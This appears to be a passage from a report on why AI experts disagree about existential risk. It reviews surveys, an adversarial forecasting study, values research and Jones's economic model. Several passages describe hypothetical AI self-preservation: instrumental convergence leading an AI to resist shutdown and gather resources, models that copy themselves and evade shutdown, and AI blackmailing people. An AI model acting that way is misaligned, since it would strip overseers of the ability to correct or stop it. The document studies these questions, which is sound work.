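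The optimists in the last row are optimistic only about avoiding extinction. They may be very worried about surveillance or weapons, and their fear of human misuse is close to that of the pessimists listed beside them.

The argument that 12 pessimists made often relies on **instrumental convergence**, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to adopt the same intermediate ones. Suppose an AI's only goal is to increase a bank balance. It can't do this once switched off, and it can do it better with more money and computers. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, though nobody gave it either aim. The same is true of almost any other goal, so a designer can't remove the danger just by choosing a harmless goal.

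Optimists answer that nobody has to build this kind of machine. LeCun argues that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species and that engineers have no reason to copy it. Four speakers argued, much as Scott Aaronson does, that any AI clever enough to wipe out humanity would be clever enough to think about right and wrong. Instrumental convergence partly answers LeCun, because it predicts that an AI would seek power as a means even if it had no desire to dominate. But it doesn't establish how strong this tendency will be in real systems.

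Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among people who work on AI. He wanted to know why experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from near zero (LeCun) to 99% (Yampolskiy). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

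The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Because the clusters are correlations between statements, one person may well hold some beliefs from each.

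Field's survey is unusual in allowing a direct comparison between safety researchers and people in industry. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
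| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

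Safety researchers and people in industry disagreed most over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On average, though, people in industry agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and they were slightly firmer than safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time. Safety researchers were much more inclined to believe that current methods could produce AGI, which is one reason to find the risk urgent.

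These comparisons depend on very few people. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers and 16.3% worked in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh and the industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that seven safety researchers and fourteen industry workers answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow. Differences of two points on the scale are probably real, but one or two more respondents could have reversed the small ones.

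Field also asked when people should build AGI. Most safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, with apparently 36% in favour of rapid development. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned towards thinking that someone could always turn a misbehaving AI off (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). Beliefs about control may determine how fast people want to go, but people who already want AGI may also find it easier to believe that it can be turned off.

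### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers can also study beliefs by having the two sides try to change each other's minds. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments, so the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment.

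The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how widely AI experts in general disagree. The sceptics were mostly skilled forecasters rather than AI builders, so the study shows why outsiders with a good record of prediction doubted the danger, and it is only indirect evidence about people who make AI for a living.

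Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall owed little to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study whose title refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

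The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If this happened, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it only 1% likely. If it did not happen, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts if the tests found no such model.

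Other cruxes would increase the disagreement between the groups. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. One concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if this happened and to about 34% if it didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts either way, because they didn't regard the researchers' opinions as evidence.

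### Agreement about AI, disagreement about time

The two groups agreed about more than their main forecasts suggest. These are their median answers:

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
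| ... between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| ... between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| ... at some point in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(Severe harm means extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in average well-being. The figures are medians, so the separate periods need not add up to the total.)

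Sceptics and concerned participants give similar probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, but the concerned participants place nearly all of the risk in this century. Sceptics thought that even after AI surpassed people at most mental work, robots would lag, companies would be slow to adopt AI, and many important tasks would still need people. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up AI research and could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people.

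People who disagree about dates differ in their beliefs, but what they conclude from the dates may depend on their values. Sceptics who care equally about all generations have nearly as much reason to worry as the concerned group, though they may feel less urgency because they expect humanity to have centuries to prepare. Other sceptics may feel less urgency because they care less about people who will live in 2450, which would be a difference in values. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which reason applies.

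The groups also disagreed about the goals AI would have. Sceptics accepted that a system might develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect those rather than others. Some argued that AI trained on human writing would absorb human values. The concerned participants thought that most goals would give a powerful system some reason to remove people, who compete with it for resources and might switch it off. One sceptic objected that such a system might not try to remove everyone, just as people don't hunt down every cockroach.

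These arguments rested on different ideas about where the burden of proof lies. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Someone who assumes success lists what has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while someone who assumes failure lists what has to go right for it to survive. These approaches can lead to very different forecasts even when people aren't especially pessimistic or optimistic about any single step. As an illustration (the figures are not the participants'), if disaster takes four independent steps, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If survival requires four independent successes, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster.

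Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these as differences in worldview. They are still differences in belief, because they concern what to expect and which evidence to trust, but no single experiment is likely to settle them.

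Agreement about the near future would not necessarily settle the disagreement about risk, because participants could interpret the same event in opposite ways. The organisers asked how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

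Events since 2023 have counted against slow timelines. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. This weakens one of the sceptics' main reasons for expecting a long wait. It has less bearing on another point of disagreement, whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

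### The same policy at 1% and at 25%

Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high. The two groups' actual forecasts for a disaster of that size were close to these figures. Someone who considers even a 1% risk unacceptable would make the same decision under either forecast.

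This makes it hard to explain the whole dispute by different estimates of the danger. If a builder gives the same 1% as these sceptics but opposes the precautions they would support, the two must differ in something else. It could be another belief, such as how much benefit to expect from AI or whether regulation would work, or it could be the weight given to the loss or the rewards of the job. We don't know how many builders are in this position, because neither the institute's study nor Field's survey compares builders' forecasts with the policies they support.

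The sceptics' low estimates also show that people can doubt the danger without a financial motive. Superforecasters had no AI product to sell and still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the concerned participants did. A builder may hold the same belief for the same reasons, though pay and competition could make it more comfortable.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount" (his abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had "heard of" it). Another 63% had at most heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. But every respondent knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms.

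Those who knew the term were somewhat more worried, but the connection was weak. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew that term well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

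Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes low concern. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and safety researchers learn these terms as part of their work. People may also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, which is much of what the theory predicts.

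Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people continued past this stage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. People also learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying a field.

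The sceptics in the 2023 study had much more time. They read Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on AI, questioned experts from DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and could summarise the concerned group's arguments well. Their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. People who have never considered the question might move further, since these sceptics had already thought about it and settled on a low estimate. But ignorance of the arguments is not a good explanation for these sceptics' low forecasts.

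## What each group ranks first

People who share the same forecasts about AI, or the same values, can still put different problems first, so we need separate evidence about which problems people would tackle first and which values they rank highest. Surveys offer some of both, though most respondents to the largest ones were academics.

### The worries researchers name

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Of these, 3,718 answered the question about their greatest worry. The team read the answers and sorted them by hand, giving each one up to three labels.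 These are some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues round the figure for existential risk to 3% and present it as a corrective to the safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But the figure depends partly on how they divided the topics. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety" (1.6%), and an answer about humans gradually losing their power under "disempowerment" (1.0%). If we add these two categories and "advanced AI" (2.0%) to existential risk and alignment, the total is at most 12%, and lower if some answers had more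 than one of these labels.

Even so, researchers worried more about what people would do with AI. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These worries outnumber worries about uncontrolled AI by about two to one on the broader count, compared with about seven to one using the 3.4% figure.

Respondents asked for their greatest worry could choose the worst danger, the most likely, the nearest or the one they thought others were neglecting, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think that danger is. Someone who expected widespread disinformation and also saw a 10% chance of human extinction could have answered "disinformation". The answer also doesn't show what a person works on, since a researcher who worries most about jobs may spend the whole week improving image recognition.

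*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports another large survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The two surveys drew on similar groups less than a year apart, so many researchers evidently see a real chance of catastrophe, but few name it as their greatest worry.

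About half of the respondents to the UCL survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the people who wanted this were not necessarily the ones who worried most about existential risk or alignment.

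O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in firms with those elsewhere, the closest their survey comes to separating builders from others. People in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. More of them named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, and almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% in universities. The differences the team reports don't include existential risk or alignment. Similar shares in industry (43%) and universities (47%) said that AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work. This is weak evidence that builders rank problems differently, especially since some researchers in firms may work on safety.

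### How much priority safety research should get

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,329 of their respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. Seventy per cent said it should have more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate survey of machine-learning researchers in which 68% favoured giving it more priority.

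This support is broad, but the question didn't ask respondents to give up any other research or accept slower progress. The definition of safety research was also broad, covering any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Half of the respondents saw bias in AI listed as an example, and this made no difference to their answers. Many respondents may have been thinking of AI ethics research as much as research on controlling superintelligence.

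Another set of questions comes closer to working priorities. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable system may carry out a request literally without doing what people really wanted, which is a version of the alignment problem. Fifty-four per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

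These researchers agree with the safety field that the problem is important and hard, but they don't put it first. They may think it is too early to make progress, or that other people are better placed to try. A safety-focused researcher could see the problem's importance and difficulty as reasons to start at once. The two groups would then differ in working priority, perhaps because they hold different beliefs about timing, but not necessarily in values.

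O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll that made 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence choose which goal to put first. In it, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. But 76% also thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so some may have turned down AGI because they thought it was out of reach, not because they put safety first.

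### The dispute over the two surveys

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey has a particular interest in existential risk. Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that polled its members, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction.

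Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, defends her AI Impacts survey and faults the one by O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL. Her main criticism is that UCL's results include only 4% of the people invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations (4.3%) and left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and didn't mention risk in its invitation, to avoid drawing replies mainly from worried researchers. Respondents who said they had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

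Grace's argument about who answered is stronger than her critics', but they reasonably object that the questions limited what people could express. An open question is better for finding out what is on researchers' minds, but it doesn't measure the probability they would give to a danger they didn't mention. The UCL result of 3% therefore doesn't refute the AI Impacts median of 5%.

Both surveys are weaker as evidence about builders. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry workers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace adds that the industry researchers who answered also gave a median risk of at least 5%, so they did not dismiss the danger. The answers are also old for a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon",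 but the AI Impacts blog had no post announcing them as of January 2026.

### What practitioners want from AI systems

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people about 12 values that an AI system might respect, such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy. They adapted their questionnaire from Schwartz's, which covers general human values. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 practitioners who build AI. After removing inattentive respondents, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively.

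Each person first chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems in general. The public chose safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety or performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

Respondents then rated seven of the values in particular situations, such as a bank using AI to judge loan applicants or a clinic using it to predict disease. Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners rated privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency as less important than the public did, even after allowing for differences in age, sex, race, education and politics. So practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness in their top five, but rated it slightly lower on its own. The two results are compatible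 because someone who rates every value lower can still rank fairness first.

This result does not prove that builders care less about safety. The questionnaire described a safe system as one that works reliably and avoids physical, emotional and psychological harm. Its examples were loans, diagnoses, advertisements and film recommendations, not AI that escapes control. People may also rate a value lower because they believe current systems already protect it well enough.

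The sample is another reason for caution. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter, and people who answer a call about responsible AI may be unusually interested in ethics. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to describe themselves as liberal (52% versus 26%), which accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. Most importantly, the study compared practitioners with the public, not with safety-focused researchers, who might also differ from the public.

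A later study suggests that many practitioners don't consult a list of values when they make decisions. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision). The interviewers described dilemmas designed to bring the same 12 values into conflict, but most participants rarely mentioned those values. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practice instead. A software engineer who held the user responsible asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager took the opposite view: "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

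A questionnaire may miss disagreements that matter at work, since two people can rank fairness equally high and still disagree about whether the company or the customer should ensure it. The eleven interviews illustrate this problem, but they are too few to show how common each attitude is.

### What alignment researchers value

The best evidence about the values of safety-focused researchers comes from a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the results. The company promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. It recruited nearly everyone through posts on two online forums, so the sample favours people who read those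 forums, but it includes staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

One part of the survey measured **moral foundations**, the basic concerns that people draw on when they judge right and wrong. The version AE Studio used has three:

| Foundation | What it covers | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | Authority, loyalty and social stability | Low | Low |
| Compassion | Care for the vulnerable, and fairness | High | Higher |
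| Liberty | Personal freedom and limits on government | Slightly towards liberty | Slightly away from it |

Accelerationists also appeal to liberty when they oppose regulation, so the two sides may share that value. But AE Studio had no sample of builders, so we can't tell whether builders would also score high on liberty.

The same problem affects the findings on temperament. Alignment researchers were more prone to negative emotions, more open to new ideas, more conscientious and more outgoing than the general population. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the field. Builders might well have given similar answers, so these results don't show that anxious people go into safety research and bold ones build AI.

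More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in general what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace, including only 5% who chose "much slower", and 39% chose a faster one. The surveys asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. Beliefs could explain much of the gap, because the alignment researchers generally thought their field was not on course to solve alignment before AGI arrived.

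Values may also matter. AE Studio found that alignment researchers' personality and moral scores predicted their opinions better than chance, and that the liberty score best predicted their view of a pause. This suggests that people with similar jobs and fears may still disagree about a pause because they weigh freedom differently. The finding isn't proof, because people who value liberty may also have different expectations about what a pause would achieve.

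Alignment researchers were much less hostile to builders' work than their support for a pause might suggest. Most disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. They also tended to reject the idea that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. AE Studio's explanation is that they expect capabilities to advance so fast anyway that their own contribution would hardly matter. If so, they could approve of alignment research that also makes AI more capable and still want the field to slow down.

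Alignment researchers wrongly predicted that their community would see capabilities and alignment as incompatible and that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. They also underestimated how hopeful others were about making progress before AGI arrived, but they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

Effective altruists also misjudged their community's priorities. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but expected their community to rank AI risk first. AE Studio points out that the movement's funding matches this expectation better than it matches members' opinions. People may therefore infer a group's priorities from where its largest funders spend money. If alignment researchers overestimate their own community's opposition to capabilities work, builders may too, since they know that community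 less well, but AE Studio did not survey any builders.

None of these studies gave builders and safety-focused researchers the same values questionnaire. Jakesch and colleagues asked practitioners what AI systems should respect, while AE Studio asked alignment researchers about their own morality. We can't combine the two sets of results to find out which group cares more about fairness, freedom or human survival.

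### AI ethics and AI safety

The quarrel between AI ethics researchers and safety-focused researchers helps test whether a dispute over priorities conceals a difference in values. Both groups want to restrain AI companies, but they often regard each other as rivals. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas) traces wider public awareness of the quarrel to the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the most heartfelt criticism of the letter came from people who were also trying to reduce AI's harms. They said it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and disregarded the damage the industry was already doing.

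In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers say that concern about extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. They say this makes those people wait for justice while others deal with a danger that may never arrive. The engineering side objects that ethics researchers' recommendations are often too vague to use, since a call for "justice", for example, doesn't tell engineers what to change in a model.

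The argument that the groups differ only in priorities starts with the overlap in their work. Ethics researchers want people affected by an automated decision to be able to understand it, and safety-focused researchers want to know what happens inside a model, so both need ways to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. Bristow and colleagues also see widespread goodwill between the groups and call the division into two camps a false binary. They propose that institutions settle differences over priorities by giving each concern its own team. This would work only if the two sides mainly disagree about how to divide limited resources.

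Roytburg and Miller reach a similar conclusion, that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They analysed 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. But they sorted papers mainly by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. In defining the measure, they don't explain how it counts these authors, so the camps may be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. Co-authorship records also don't show why people stay apart. Researchers could rarely write papers together because they hold different values, or simply because they attend different conferences.

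The dispute may also go deeper than priorities. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If a bank wants to avoid lending in poor neighbourhoods and its AI system does so, the system is aligned with its owner's intentions, and a researcher concerned only with control would have nothing to fix. An ethics researcher would ask why the bank's interests should decide where it lends, and more money for both fields wouldn't settle that question.

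Even this example doesn't show that the two groups have different values. A safety-focused researcher might find the bank's policy just as unfair but think the law should deal with it. The two sides would then disagree only about who should fix the problem.

If there were enough time and money for both fields, the complaint about diverted talent and funding would disappear. So would any need for people harmed today to wait their turn. At least three disagreements could remain:

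- **Whether the danger is real.** An ethics researcher who thinks extinction through AI is a fantasy would still object to policies based on it. This is a difference in beliefs.
- **Who gains from talking about it.** Van Erven complained that vague talk of extinction serves as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can exploit stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI for financial gain, whether or not the stories are true. Safety-focused researchers could accept this and still think the warning necessary.
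- **How much future people count.** Some safety-focused researchers are longtermists, who consider protecting the distant future one of the most important moral tasks. They might still put extinction first if everyone agreed that its probability was very small. Someone who gives more weight to people who are suffering now would not. This is a difference in value weights.

The last of these is the clearest candidate for a difference in values, but we don't know how many people it divides. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey agreed that long-term causes should be their movement's main focus, although the movement has a reputation for putting them first.

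A partial version of the resources test has already happened. The number of ethics and safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Over the whole period, the two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,959 papers using only ethics terms and 2,874 using only safety terms. Safety research has not crowded ethics research out of these conferences, but Roytburg and Miller still describe a growing schism. Part of the reason may be that some resources can't grow this way. A legislature that spends a hearing on human extinction can't spend the same hours on biased hiring software.

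## How much risk the benefits of AI are worth, and to whom

Even people who agree about AI's benefits and dangers may disagree about whether to build it, because they weigh the two differently. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how large such a disagreement can be.

### Growth against survival

In Jones's simplest model, a society decides how long to use a powerful AI system. During use, each person's consumption grows at an annual rate g, and the annual risk that everyone dies is d. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT).

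The society also needs to know what it stands to lose, which Jones measures with v(c), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Another year of AI therefore costs d × v(c) and brings a gain of g, both as a share of a year's consumption. The society should continue while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when

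g = d·v(c)

The yearly risk stays the same, but v rises as people grow richer, because a richer person has more to lose by dying and gains less from another pay rise. How fast v rises depends on the risk-aversion parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption comes to add less to well-being. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. When γ is 2, the gains shrink so fast that no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

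Jones sets g at 10%, five times the long-run American growth rate, and d at 1%. The society should then use AI until v reaches 10. If today's consumption is 1, logarithmic utility makes v equal to 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's.

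| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2.4% |

People in all three rows agree on how fast the economy would grow and how dangerous AI is. But one would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while another would stop before the chance reached one in forty.

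Small differences in belief about the risk can matter just as much. If the yearly risk were 2%, g divided by d would be 5, which is below today's v of 6, and nobody in the table should use the AI at all. At the start, none of them would accept a risk above about 1.7% a year. Jones says that he made up both risk figures and that the real uncertainty surely covers both. Two people with the same γ whose estimates of the yearly risk differ by one percentage point could therefore disagree more about using the AI than two people with different γs.

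The model is deliberately crude. In it, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so "40 years" describes how much AI the society uses rather than a timetable. Everyone in the model is also equally rich. Jones points out that in reality poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. Well-paid AI engineers should therefore be less keen on the gamble than most of humanity, and if they are keener, their wealth doesn't explain it.

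### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI reduces deaths from disease and old age. The society now takes the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI, and the economy would grow by 2% a year without it. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI delivers if all goes well:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
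|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For someone with a γ of 2, that raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, whereas infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

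People with different attitudes to wealth also agree more closely on how much risk to accept if AI lengthens lives. Someone with a γ of 2 then accepts nearly the same risk as someone with a γ of 3, rather than more than twice as much. A dispute between a builder who expects AI to defeat ageing and a safety researcher who expects only faster economic growth may therefore be mostly about what AI will do.

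Jones assumes that society must adopt AI now or never, which makes the acceptable risks look high. He accepts that society may do better to wait until research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice under some assumptions.

The other assumption is that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual faces the same risk either way. But many people feel that extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they would accept less risk than his table allows. One reason they may feel this way is that extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

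### People alive now and people who may never exist

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that 10²³ people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has about 10 trillion stars, with 10 billion people living around each. On this estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

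Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the most well-being possible, whoever enjoys it, should put safety ahead of the speed of technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of this future, while extinction would lose all of it. By Bostrom's calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

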